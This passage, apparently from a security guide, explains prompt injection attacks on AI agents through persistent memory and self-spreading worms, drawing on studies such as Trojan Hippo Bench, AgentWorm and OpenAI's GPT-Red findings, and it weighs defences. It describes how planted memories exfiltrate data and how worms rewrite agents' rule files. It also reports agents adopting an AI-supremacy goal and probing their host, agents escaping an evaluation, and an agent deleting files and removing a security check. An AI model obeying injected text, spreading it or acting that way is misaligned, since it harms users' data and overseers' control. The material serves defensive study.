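Users can reasonably decide whether their data is private, but they usually can't tell whether a tool has a hidden way to send it out. They also shouldn't have to reassess the risk each time they add a connector. The application hosting the agent is better placed to do that because it has the complete list of connectors, and it could warn the user when a new one completes the trifecta. Until applications do so reliably, a cautious user can assume that any connector that contacts the internet both brings in untrusted content and can send data out, and then check only whether the same agent can read anything private. This approach will sometimes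 exclude a safe combination, but it doesn't depend on accurate tool descriptions.

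## Persistent memory and delayed attacks

Persistent memory is stored text that the harness loads into an agent's context in later sessions. It lets an agent act on something it read last week, which a list of the agent's tools doesn't show. With it, the email assistant can remember that its user likes short replies. But if the assistant reads an email containing a stranger's instruction, memory can also carry that instruction into a later session in which the assistant opens no email.

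### Kinds of memory and how they return

| Kind of memory | What writes it | When it returns to the context |
|---|---|---|
| Saved facts, such as "prefers short replies" | The model, by calling a memory tool | In every session, or only when the user's request is on a related subject |
| Summaries of past conversations | Often a separate program or model working in the background | When a search or a second model picks them as relevant |
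| Instruction files, such as a coding agent's notes on a project | The user or the agent | When a session starts |
| Scheduled tasks, such as a weekly report | The user or the agent | At the set time, as the request that starts the session |

Products differ in how many saved memories they load. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) compare three methods in *Hidden in Memory*. ChatGPT places every saved memory in the context. Mem0, a widely used open-source memory program, searches for the memories closest in meaning to the user's request. In a third design, which the researchers liken to Claude's, a separate model chooses the relevant memories. When the researchers planted false memories in this third design, the model picked the false memory for 90–98% of later requests on a related subject, but for only 3–18% of unrelated ones. A planted memory can therefore go unnoticed until its subject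 comes up.

### Monday's email and Friday's theft

Suppose the email assistant's user has followed Willison's advice and set a rule that the assistant can send only in sessions where it opens no mail or web pages. The table shows which ingredients each session appears to have.

| Day | What happens | Private data | Untrusted content | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The user asks for a summary of new mail. The assistant reads the attacker's email and saves an instruction from it as a user preference. | Yes | Yes | No |
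| Tuesday to Thursday | The user asks for help with a speech and a shopping list. The saved instruction has no effect. | Little | No | Yes |
| Friday | The user types in their income and asks for an email to their accountant. The assistant loads the saved instruction and sends a copy to the attacker. | Yes | Apparently not | Yes |

Every session passes the check, but the theft succeeds because Friday's session loaded untrusted content from memory. Deleting the attacker's email on Tuesday would not have helped, because the assistant had already made its own note. Meta's Rule of Two, which also counts capabilities within a session, has the same gap unless loaded memory is treated as untrusted input.

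Storing an injected instruction in memory can also give it more authority. It first reaches the model as the result of a tool call, which many defences treat as untrusted. In a later session, the harness may put it in the system prompt, next to the developer's standing instructions. Das, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trojan Hippo Bench* that models trust this part of the prompt more, so defences built for tool results miss the stored instruction.

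### False memories in ChatGPT

Rehberger showed in May 2024, soon after OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory feature, that he could plant lasting false memories in it. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes three routes: a connected Google Doc, an uploaded image and a web page. The document and the image worked readily. After reading the web page, ChatGPT at first refused to call its memory tool, but Rehberger got past this a few times and concluded that the refusal came from the model rather than a rule in the harness. He could plant dozens of false memories at once or delete all the real ones.

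OpenAI closed his report as a "Model Safety Issue" rather than a security vulnerability. Rehberger disagreed because a false memory affects every later conversation. In June he sent OpenAI a more alarming demonstration, in which a web page planted an instruction to leak everything the user typed from then on. The data was sent out in the address of an invisible image. OpenAI had introduced a check against such images in December 2023, but it ran in each application, not on OpenAI's servers, and the new macOS application could still leak data this way.

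OpenAI fixed the macOS application in September 2024. According to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, the fix blocked data exfiltration, but websites and documents could still plant memories. A planted memory can do damage even without exfiltration. In Embrace The Red's *Sorry, ChatGPT Is Under Maintenance*, Rehberger used one to make ChatGPT stop working for a user until they deleted the entry. OODA Loop's *New hack uses prompt injection to corrupt Gemini’s long-term memory* reports that he later planted lasting memories in Google's Gemini.

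ChatGPT's memory has since become harder to inspect. In 2024, ChatGPT showed a "Memory updated" notice above its reply when it saved something, and the user could click the notice to see the entry. In April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, it also began drawing on all past conversations. A background process, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", now selects what to keep from them. To remove a fact completely, a user may have to delete it from the memory summary, saved memories, old chats, files and connected apps. OpenAI warns that deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory created from it.

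Outside text can still plant false memories in an agent. Pulipaka and colleagues used one model to write attacks and another to criticise them, then hid the attacks in documents such as news articles and legal filings. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 99.8% of trials when it concerned the user's preferences or beliefs, and in 91.5% when it concerned actions the agent should take. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 64.2% and 6.5%. The researchers also tried 25 attacks by hand on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites, and 24 worked on each. They chose these from attacks that had already succeeded in testing, so the result shows that the products are vulnerable but not how often a typical attack would work.

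Ordinary businesses have started planting memories as well. In February 2026 Microsoft reported finding 50 different prompts from 31 companies in links emailed over 60 days. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft observed the attempts and says their success varied between assistants, so the number of people who now get biased recommendations is unknown.

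### Trojan Hippo Bench

Rehberger showed that delayed data theft was possible, and Das and colleagues measured how often it succeeds. An agent is exposed to this attack if it has persistent memory, a tool that reads untrusted content and a tool that sends data out. It doesn't need access to private data beforehand, because the user types it in later.

The agent in the test is a simulated email assistant that can read and search an inbox and send, reply to or forward messages. The attacker sends it one email, and the assistant stores an instruction from that email, which stays dormant until the user brings up finance, health, tax, a legal matter or their identity documents. In the tax case, for example, the user lists their employer, income and expenses and asks what they can deduct. The attack counts as a success only if all the personal details in the user's message reach the attacker.

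Software wrote the attack emails by trying variants on a copy of the assistant and refining the best ones for up to 40 rounds. This method assumes the attacker knows the assistant's system prompt, tools and type of memory. That assumption is generous to the attacker, although a determined one could build a similar copy. The researchers then tested each email on new cases, 20 for each type of memory, and ran each case three times. The table gives the attack success rates after 100 harmless sessions with no defence.

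| Type of memory | What the assistant loads | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| List of saved facts | The whole list | 85% | 15% | 5% |
| Facts extracted by Mem0 | The ten closest to the user's message | 80% | 85% | 0% |
| Searchable transcripts | The eight closest passages | 85% | 80% | 70% |
| Running history | As much recent conversation as fits | 100% | 60% | 35% |

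The GPT-5 figures are probably too low, because the researchers reused emails written to fool GPT-5-mini. No type of memory was safe with every model. The success rate did not steadily decline over the 100 sessions, but it varied a lot with the order of the harmless sessions. In 20 trials of the running history with the order shuffled, 14 had a success rate of 100% and the rest were much lower, so small differences in the table mean little. All three models are older than today's best.

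Das and colleagues then tested four defences. The results below are for Gemini 3.1 Pro with searchable transcripts. "Tainted" text comes from untrusted content or from a session that contained some.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | What suffers most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 99% | Nothing |
| Store only the user's messages | 5% | 89% | Recalling the assistant's own earlier suggestions |
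| Save nothing after a session reads mail | 5% | 71% | Remembering anything from those sessions |
| Limit each stored entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Memories that need more room |
| Block sending in any tainted session | 0% | 71% | Reading mail and then replying to it |

The average for completed tasks covers seven kinds of task and doesn't show how badly some of them fare. An assistant that does five kinds perfectly and always fails at the other two scores 71% (5/7 ≈ 0.71). For a person who mostly wants help answering mail, the last defence removes the main reason to have the assistant. The researchers also report the harmonic mean, which drops to zero if any kind of task fails completely. With Gemini, it was zero for this defence with every type of memory.

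The simpler defences have gaps. The 80-character limit made no difference to Gemini with a list of saved facts. A short instruction fits within the limit, and 85% of attacks still succeeded. Storing only the user's messages can't protect that kind of list, since a hijacked model can call the memory tool itself. This defence would also let through the companies' prompts that Microsoft found, because they arrive as the user's own message.

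### MemoryTrap

Cisco researchers Idan Habler and Amy Chang planted false notes in the memory of Claude Code. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* calls the flaw MemoryTrap. In their demonstration, a user asked the agent to set up a project downloaded from the internet. The agent offered to install the software packages the project needed, and the user approved.

During installation, one package ran a script that overwrote the agent's notes for every project on the computer and changed a settings file to add the attacker's text to every future prompt. The script also turned the memory feature back on if the user had turned it off. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of its notes into the system prompt, where the model treated them as rules. When the researchers asked where to keep a secret key, the agent recommended a source code file that other people could see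 and gave no warning.

Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. It also told Cisco that it trusts any program running under the user's account to change the agent's settings and memories, and that users are responsible for checking the packages they install. Anthropic has a point, since an attacker who can run a program on someone's computer can steal files without involving the agent. The demonstration shows that an attack can outlast its cause, because removing the package would leave the false notes in place, but it doesn't show that text alone could have rewritten the notes. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* (2026), Habler warns that false notes like these can also reach other users and agents.

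### Stolen, planted and mistaken memories

An attacker can steal from an agent's memory without changing it, as Ayush Paul did through Claude's web fetch tool. Blocking the channels that send data out prevents this theft even if the memory is badly protected. Planting a memory changes what is stored and may not require sending data out. Rehberger's macOS attack combined planting and theft by adding an entry that caused every later conversation to be sent to the attacker.

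Memory can also be wrong without any attacker. OpenAI's example of a saved memory is a trip to Singapore in July, which is misleading by August if nobody updates it. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* gives OpenAI's own score for factual recall as 82.8% in 2026, up from 67.9% a year earlier. *PerMIT* (2026) notes that when several people share an agent's memory, one person's information can unintentionally distort another's results. An honest mistake can be as harmful as a planted one, for example if the email assistant has a supplier's old bank account in memory and sends a payment there.

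### Recording where a memory came from

A useful record would show which session created a memory entry and which email, page or message it came from. The user could then find and delete everything that came from a malicious email, and correct a fact at its source. ChatGPT offers part of this. According to AI Toolbox, a secondary source, some of ChatGPT's personalised replies list their sources, but the memory summary may leave some out.

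The record has to carry over when an entry is copied. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) put one malicious instruction into a tool result and followed it through five memory systems, using GPT-5.6 Luna. An agent that obeys a stored instruction may then save a note of what it did, and that note looks like established practice. With attacks tuned to each system, 37–63% of the later sessions that loaded the malicious text loaded at least one such copy. Deleting only the original entry would have left these copies in memory.

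### Asking before saving

Rehberger recommended letting the user decide before an agent acts on untrusted content, and always requiring confirmation before it deletes all its memories. Asking the user before each save would expose a crude false memory, but would work less well against an entry such as "send copies of invoices to the accounts address", which sounds like something the user might have said. A background process that reviews old conversations also has no natural moment to ask. The benchmarks test models and rules, not people, so they don't measure how often users would spot a false entry.

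Letting a model decide what to save is convenient but unreliable. Pulipaka and colleagues used software to refine the instructions that tell a model not to save memories from outside text. This cut the attack's success rate against GPT-5.5 from 99.8% to 1.2%, but an attack adapted to the new instructions raised it to 15.2%. For Kimi K2.6, the adapted attack raised the rate from 6.2% to 64.6%. *MemPoison* (2026) likewise found that filters on new memory entries did much worse against anything subtler than a direct false statement. Some entries look harmless when the filter checks them and do damage only in combination with others.

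### Letting memories expire

Expiry dates work well for facts that go stale, such as travel plans. They give less protection against planted memories, because an attack can succeed before the memory expires, and a copy of the memory gets a new expiry date unless it keeps the original's. Expiry also removes preferences the user wanted the assistant to keep. Microsoft's advice to clear an assistant's memory from time to time has the same advantages and drawbacks.

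Two studies got different results on whether planted memories fade by themselves, but they measured different things. Das and colleagues waited for the one subject that would trigger the attack and found no decline over 100 sessions. Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many unrelated to the trigger, and found that the malicious text affected fewer tasks over time in four of their five systems. When the memory already held about 50 earlier conversations, the text affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. But in the worst system it still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs, and a thief may need only one success.

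### Treating tainted memory as untrusted content

The most dependable remedy is the last defence that Das and colleagues tested, because it doesn't rely on anyone recognising a malicious entry. The harness follows four rules:

1. A session becomes tainted when it reads outside content or loads a tainted memory.
2. It stays tainted until it ends.
3. Everything it saves is tainted.
4. A tainted session can't send anything out.

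The rules make Friday's theft from the email assistant's user impossible. Friday's session has to load Monday's instruction to carry out the theft, but the harness marked that instruction as tainted because Monday's session had read mail. Loading it taints Friday's session, and a tainted session can't send the user's income to the attacker, however persuasive the email was.

The proof assumes that the harness labels every entry correctly and accounts for every way data can leave, including web fetches and images. Das and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might still pass tainted text into an entry without the label. The fourth rule covers only sending, so a planted memory could still make the assistant delete mail or recommend the wrong supplier.

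The taint can also spread until it covers most of an agent's work. If the harness loads every saved fact in every session, one tainted entry blocks sending in every session until someone removes the entry. Loading only relevant entries blocks fewer sessions, but each tainted session can still create more tainted entries. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes how saving and loading memories freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

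The user could read an entry and then clear its label, so that a harmless note taken from a colleague's email didn't block Friday's message to the accountant. The user would again have to judge whether entries were genuine, but only those that came from outside and were worth keeping.

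## Prompt injections that spread from assistant to assistant

A stranger's instruction can wait in an agent's memory for a later session. It can also move to a different agent, if the first agent copies it into something the second one reads. A prompt injection worm is an injection that makes a hijacked agent pass the same injection on to other agents. It spreads by repeating four steps:

1. The injection arrives in something an agent reads, such as an email.
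2. The agent follows it.
3. The agent copies the injection into its own output, such as a reply.
4. The output reaches another agent, which reads it as incoming text.

Suppose an email assistant reads a supplier's note that contains a worm, and the user then asks the assistant to answer three colleagues. The assistant copies the injection into all three replies. If the colleagues have similar assistants, those may copy it into their own users' emails. The attacker sends only the first email, and the later copies come from people the recipients know, so a rule that allows mail from colleagues won't block them.

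The spread stops if any step fails. For example, an agent might follow the injection but shorten it so much in its reply that the next agent ignores what is left.

### What an injection needs in order to spread

An agent can spread a worm if it reads untrusted content and produces output that other agents read, even if it has no access to private data. For example, an assistant that only reads a public newsletter and sends email could infect the assistants of everyone it writes to. Access to private data adds to the damage, because each newly infected agent exposes a different user's files and mail.

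A worm spreads through output that other agents read, whether or not that output leaves the company. For example, a comment in a shared code project may never leave the company, but every agent that works on the project will read it. EchoLeak, by contrast, sent data out in the address of an image. The address reached the attacker's server but no other assistant, so a worm could not have spread that way. A company that stops its assistants from contacting outsiders therefore blocks most data theft, but a worm that gets in can still move between employees' assistants.

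### Malware that uses a model

The phrase "AI worm" can also mean malware that uses a language model to break into computers. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built one and released it on an isolated network of 33 machines. The program gets into a computer through a security weakness, copies itself there and uses a model to work out how to attack the next one. When it takes over a computer with a suitable graphics processor, it runs the model there, so the attacker pays nothing for computing and needs no account with an AI company. In 15 seven-day runs, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines.

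The victims of such a program may not use AI. A prompt injection worm, by contrast, is only text, and it spreads because the victims' own assistants act on it with their users' permissions. Fixing security weaknesses and isolating parts of a network can slow Guan and colleagues' program, but training commercial models to refuse doesn't affect it, because the attacker supplies the model. The victim's model is the first barrier against a prompt injection worm, and there may be no software flaw to fix. The two kinds of attack can overlap if a hijacked agent can run commands, since the injected text can then make it install ordinary malware.

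### The first demonstrations

In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi described Morris II, an AI worm named after one that disrupted the internet in 1988. It targeted email assistants that store incoming mail and retrieve relevant messages when they write a reply. An injection in a stored email could therefore enter the assistant's context when it wrote a later reply, and be sent out with that reply. Elgan reports tests with ChatGPT, Gemini and the open-source model LLaVA in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*.

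Donghyun Lee and Mo Tiwari's *Prompt Infection*, from the same year, showed that in systems where several agents work together, instructions can be copied directly from one model to another without having to go through a store of old mail.

Later researchers considered both results limited. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that Morris II ran on simplified assistants and stopped spreading once those assistants no longer retrieved the infected email. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) adds that both attacks were hand-built for particular applications and that neither lasted from one session to the next.

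### AgentWorm

Zhang and colleagues tested a worm that persisted across sessions. They ran several copies of the personal assistant OpenClaw on one computer, connected by a simulated chat channel. OpenClaw loads its operating rules from a text file at the start of every session, and the agent can edit that file. The worm made the agent add two rules to it. One started the attacker's task at the beginning of each session, and the other made the agent pass the worm on when the agent was active in a shared channel.

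The researchers infected the first agent themselves. It then tried to infect a second one by sharing a link to a web page, recommending a skill from ClawHub, or sending the instructions directly in a message. The worm carried one of three tasks: collecting information about the computer, wasting its computing power, or fetching further commands from the attacker's server. With five models and 50 trials of each combination, that makes

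3 × 3 × 5 × 50 = 2,250 trials.

A trial counted as a success only if the second agent saved the rules, carried out the task after a restart and then included the worm in its answer to a routine request. The table gives the success rate.

| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes | All routes, first attempt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% | 62% |
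| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% | 46% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% | 22% |
| All five | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% | – |

The last column matters because the infected agent could make up to three attempts per trial, each with up to eight conversational turns. For Kimi-K2.5, the extra attempts nearly doubled the success rate. The simulated chat included no people, who might well have stepped in if they had seen an assistant repeatedly ask for changes to another assistant's rules.

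Skills were the most successful route for four of the five models, which fits AgentTrap's finding about malicious steps that look like ordinary setup. But the researchers' scripts had already installed the skill packages, so the 82% is probably weak evidence of how readily an agent would download a skill that another agent recommended.

In Zhang and colleagues' trials, when the worm reached GLM-5 by direct message, it succeeded 62% of the time if its task was to collect information, but only 16% of the time if its task was to fetch commands from a server. These results don't support their conclusion that the worm's success depends entirely on its route and not on its task.

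The researchers restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 further trials, and no agent removed the worm from the rules file.

They also started 90 chains to see how far the worm would travel by itself, stopping each chain after five hops from one agent to the next. The average length was 4.8 hops for skills, 4.1 for web pages and 3.0 for direct messages. With skills and web pages, each agent passes on only a reference to the same package or page, so the tenth copy would be identical to the first. With direct messages, each agent's model rewrites the text, which becomes vaguer and less authoritative along the way. Unless the paper specifies otherwise, its experiments used Minimax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models, so these averages may be too high for most models.

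The attack also works on Hermes Agent, a separately developed assistant that scans skills before installing them. Zhang and colleagues adapted the skill route to Hermes Agent, and it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials with Minimax-M2.5, compared with 91% on OpenClaw.

### Sandboxing and command restrictions

OpenClaw already had a setting that stopped the worm. With its sandbox turned on, the agent's tools work in a temporary container, and any changes they make to the rules file disappear when the session ends. Zhang and colleagues repeated the attacks on four of the models with the sandbox on, and none succeeded. They ran only five trials per combination of route and task, but the result doesn't depend on the sample size because the changes never reach the real file.

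A second setting, which restricts the commands an agent can run, also brought the success rate down to zero, but only because the agents could no longer carry out the attacker's task. They still saved the worm in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%, hardly less than without the restriction. An administrator who looked only for traces of the attacker's task would find none on these computers, although the worm was still in the rules file and the agents were infecting others.

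The sandbox stops this worm because the worm relies on a saved file. But a sandboxed agent can send messages if its user allows it, so a worm that copies itself within one session might still spread. Morris II and Prompt Infection spread without changing an agent's rules.

Few users seem to turn on either setting. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub and found that none enabled the sandbox and three restricted commands. The sample is small and probably unrepresentative, because many of the files were templates and people who take security seriously may be less likely to publish their configuration.

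### When an infection grows

The basic condition for growth is the same as for a disease. If an infected agent contacts *k* other agents in each cycle and each contact leads to a new infection with probability *p*, the expected number of new infections is

*R* = *k* × *p*.

If each agent spreads the worm for one cycle and then stops, the infection grows when *R* is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. Zhang and colleagues assume five contacts per cycle, which gives an *R* of 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. With five contacts, the success rate would have to fall below 20% to bring *R* below 1.

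The agents in the experiment kept spreading the injection after the first cycle. If every infected agent stays infected, the number of infected agents is multiplied by 1 + *R* in each early cycle. At *R* = 4.2, one infected agent becomes about five after one cycle, 27 after two and nearly 20,000 after six, about half of the 40,000 OpenClaw installations in Zhang and colleagues' projection. Even at *R* = 0.5, the number would grow, though more slowly, unless people cleaned the infected agents.

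The projection allows for cleaning. Suppose a share *c* of infected agents is clean again after each cycle but can catch the worm again. The infected share of the population then levels off at

1 − ln(1/(1 − *c*)) / ln(1 + *R*).

For Kimi-K2.5 with 5% cleaned per cycle, the infected share is 1 − 0.051/1.099, or about 95%. If people clean half of the infected agents in every cycle, the share is still 37% for Kimi-K2.5 and 58% for Minimax-M2.5. At that rate, the threshold is again *R* = 1, because halving the number of infected agents cancels a doubling.

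All these figures depend on the assumed five contacts, a number Zhang and colleagues call conservative but did not measure. The figure of 40,000 is the number of active installations, including any assistants that exchange messages only with their owners and so have no contacts in this sense. Suppose an assistant writes to five people per cycle, but only one in ten of them has an agent that will read the message and can act on it. Then *k* is 0.5, and *R* is only 0.42 even with Minimax-M2.5.

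The projection also assumes that all agents mix uniformly and have the same number of contacts. In reality, colleagues mostly write to each other, so an infected agent would soon be sending the worm to agents that already have it, and the spread could slow long before it reached most of the population. But uneven contact can also help a worm. In a channel with 200 agents, one post reaches 199 others, so a few busy channels could keep an infection going even if the average assistant has hardly any contacts.

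The success rates used for *p* could also be too high or too low. They come from a quiet test chat where the worm could try repeatedly, which makes them too high for most real settings. But they leave out agents that refuse the attacker's task and still pass the worm on. Kimi-K2.5 passed it on in 55% of trials, and using that figure raises its *R* from 2.0 to 2.75.

### Write, re-read, act

Zha and Wang looked for the sequence of events that such worms have in common. They write it as

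*W*(*f*) ≺ *R*(*f*) ≺ *A*,

where ≺ means "happens before". (This *R* stands for a read and has nothing to do with the growth number.) First, an agent writes text that an attacker has influenced to a file *f*. Later, something loads *f* back into the model's context. Then the agent takes a high-risk action, such as running a command, changing its settings or sending a message.

Friday's theft from the email assistant's user followed the same sequence. The file was a memory entry, and the action was the email to the attacker. In a worm, the action is a message to another agent, which may save the text in its own file and restart the sequence. The three events can be days apart, so a filter that checks one request at a time may not flag any of them.

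The researchers demonstrated the sequence on three open-source agent frameworks, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes. In each framework, one message from an ordinary account started a chain of three infected agents. In another three-hop chain, the worm crossed from one framework to another through a shared chat channel without being modified for the second framework. No one had to act after the first message, because these frameworks wake their agents at intervals to check a list of pending tasks, and the worm had written itself into that list.

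In one of the frameworks, an infected agent needed permission to send messages to spread the worm and permission to write files to keep it. Turning off one permission blocked only the step that needed it. Turning off both blocked both steps but left the agent of little use.

A worm can also gain permissions that the first agent lacks. In one test, an agent that could only use files and messages passed the worm to an agent that could run any command, and the second agent carried out the attacker's instructions. A company that gives its customer-facing agent few permissions is therefore still at risk if a more powerful agent reads and acts on that agent's messages.

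Zha and Wang report that the attack worked every time with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither of which is recent, but they don't say how many trials they ran. They also found that models followed injected text more often when the framework loaded it as part of the user's request than when it was in the system prompt. This doesn't contradict Das and colleagues, who compared the system prompt with the results of tool calls.

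### A defence with a proof

Zha and Wang's defence, RTW-A, interrupts the sequence at different points for different kinds of file:

- The agent can't change the files that define its identity and basic rules. Only an administrator can, through a separate channel.
- The harness labels any file that contains outside text, or text written under its influence, as tainted. It refuses to load a tainted file into the model's context while the agent can still take high-risk actions. An ordinary program may still check the file, as long as it returns only something like an error code.
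- New memories go into a separate store that the harness doesn't load automatically. It moves an entry to trusted memory only if the entry fits a fixed format, which has no place for commands or future instructions.
- After the agent reads an email, a web page or another agent's message, the harness blocks high-risk actions or requires approval for them.

The proof that no worm can persist covers two cases, and in both the harness stops the worm from completing its sequence. If the attacker's text comes back from a file, the harness refuses to load it. If the text arrives from outside for the first time, the harness lets the agent read it but blocks the high-risk action that would save it for later use or send it on.

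The theorem holds only if the harness checks every read that reaches the model and every high-risk action. Labels must also persist across sessions and stay with a file when someone renames it, and the system must have a record of which files were clean at the start. Everything a tainted model writes must get the taint label, and only something outside the model may remove it.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so the proof is mainly useful as a check that the rules leave no gap between the two cases. It is much harder to establish that a real harness meets the assumptions. One forgotten preview feature that sends text out, or one program that copies a file without its label, would break them. The proof covers only actions that the harness blocks. If the harness prompts the user to decide instead, the guarantee depends on the user's answer. A protected agent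 won't pass the worm on, but unprotected agents around it can still infect each other.

Zha and Wang report that the defence blocked all their attacks in the one framework where they tried it and did not disrupt legitimate work. They give no figures on disruption, and the claim that there was none is hard to reconcile with their definition of a high-risk action, which includes sending a message to any other agent or outside system. Under that definition, the email assistant needs approval to answer any email it has just read. Das and colleagues' similar rule had the same drawback.

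### Ideas that spread by persuasion

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents would spread a goal or belief that another agent had persuaded them to adopt. In the main experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. The researchers gave one agent a system prompt containing an idea and the aim of spreading it, and allowed that agent only to send direct messages. The first agent got the idea from its operator, so this is not prompt injection, but the effect on the other five is relevant to how a worm would spread.

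Two of the ideas, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly harmless. The others were the supremacy of one country and the supremacy of AI over humans. A separate model improved the opening prompts over many rounds by keeping the versions that spread best. An agent counted as infected only if its memory file clearly promoted the idea at the end.

The harmless ideas spread more easily than the harmful ones. The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, and in one run the agents abandoned their project and began probing the cloud service they were running on. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not adopt it. But a group of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents adopted the cause of whales and started a project on underwater sound, so a model that resists harmful ideas may still let another agent change its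 task.

The ideas spread much less when the first agent had to go through one other agent to reach the rest than when it could message them all directly, because the ideas often failed to get past that intermediary. A growth model with uniform mixing leaves out such bottlenecks.

Adding a brief warning about self-propagating ideas to the agents' system prompts protected them almost completely. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is real but limited for now, and that these ideas are fairly easy to defend against.

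Warnings worked much less well against AgentWorm. Zhang and colleagues tested three sets of safety instructions that OpenClaw users had published, each in 180 trials with four models. Without a warning, the worm succeeded in 65% of trials. General advice to be careful reduced this to 55%, and telling the agent to treat outside text as data reduced it to 53%. Explicitly banning the agent from changing its own rules in response to requests in messages, web pages or skills reduced it to 37%.

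The difference probably comes from what each attack looks like. An agent that receives a passionate message about AI supremacy in the middle of a coding task can easily connect it with a warning about spreading ideas. AgentWorm's text looks like routine setup. Once the agent saves it, the agent's context contains both the warning and the worm's instructions, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model often gave them equal weight and followed the more specific one. A warning may also stop working once attackers adapt to it, as happened with the memory instructions Pulipaka and colleagues tested.

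### OpenAI's self-replicating injections

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published "Self-replicating prompt injections exist", a post about attacks found by GPT-Red. OpenAI trained this model to attack its other models by sending a prompt, observing the response and trying again. The Chinese trade publication CBINEWS reported in *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) that OpenAI discovered the attacks in June while using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. The attacker's goals included making the model repeat the injection somewhere other people could see it.

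In the simplest example, a user asked an assistant to answer an email about a training appointment. A hidden instruction in the email made the assistant write in a different language and quote the whole email in its reply, so the reply also contained the instruction. The assistant needed only permission to read and answer mail. Many mail programs quote the original message automatically, so a worm may not always depend on the model to copy it.

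*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes other examples that did more damage. In one, a false system warning led an agent to delete a folder of reports and then copy the attack into a file. In another, the agent removed a security check from the script that builds a program. In a third, on the workplace chat service Slack, the agent followed a trail of messages away from its user's task, messaged other people and reposted the injection. The Slack example used GPT-5.5, and the email and file examples used internal models based on GPT-5.4-mini.

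These examples cover less of the cycle than AgentWorm does. In each one, a single agent followed the injection and copied it, but no second agent read the copy. All the tools were simulated. The results show that OpenAI's models could complete the first three steps, but not how often they would do so, because GPT-Red was searching for this behaviour.

OpenAI has made self-replication one of GPT-Red's goals when it attacks models in training, and expects future models to resist it better. That could help considerably, because a lower success rate directly reduces *R*. With five contacts, *R* would fall to 0.5 if one attempt in ten succeeded, and an infection would die out if people cleaned infected agents quickly enough.

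A worm can spread through shared documents as well as through messages. In 2026 Håkon Måløy described one for Copilot in Microsoft Word. A document assistant can spread a worm if it reads files from other people and writes text into files that other people's assistants will open.

### Whether laboratory spread would carry over

Neither the research nor OpenAI's disclosure describes an outbreak among deployed assistants. According to CBINEWS, OpenAI said it had seen no sign of self-replicating injections outside its training environments, including in real security incidents. Zhang and colleagues ran all their attacks on their own isolated systems, as did Zha and Wang. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face involved many agents but was not a prompt injection worm. Cross explains that those agents had escaped from an OpenAI security evaluation, whereas a prompt injection worm spreads through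 untrusted text.

No outbreak is known, but that is only moderately reassuring. A worm that only copied itself into replies could easily go unnoticed, and the agents with restricted commands in Zhang and colleagues' tests would have given their owners little reason to look. But a fast-growing worm would leave nearly identical messages in thousands of mailboxes, and somebody would probably notice them.

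Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly than theirs did. In busy channels, other messages compete for the model's attention, people may notice a strange request, and chat services limit or filter what agents can post. Some owners will also have changed the default settings. A worm that works on one model may also stop when it reaches an assistant that uses another. None of AgentWorm's five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and in Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiment, the models from OpenAI and Anthropic resisted the harmful idea that spread among others.

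However, an attacker can try many versions at almost no cost and needs only one that spreads. Agents often summarise messages before passing them on, and Zha and Wang found that software could rewrite an injection so that more of its effect survived summarising. They don't say how much more. The three-hop chain across frameworks shows that an injection can also spread between agents running different software. Contact between agents is likely to increase as more people let assistants answer their mail and join group chats, which would raise *k* even if models became no easier to fool.

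The most reliable laboratory routes depend on a single online source that can be removed, which the growth model leaves out. AgentWorm's web and skill versions made exact copies because every infected agent pointed to the same page or package. If a hosting company removed that page, or ClawHub removed that skill, agents that had not yet fetched it would be safe, however many messages recommended it. Agents already infected would still need cleaning. A worm that carries its full text in each message doesn't depend on a single source, but in Zhang and colleagues' tests those copies deteriorated, and the chains averaged three hops.

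## Assistants whose ordinary work needs all three capabilities

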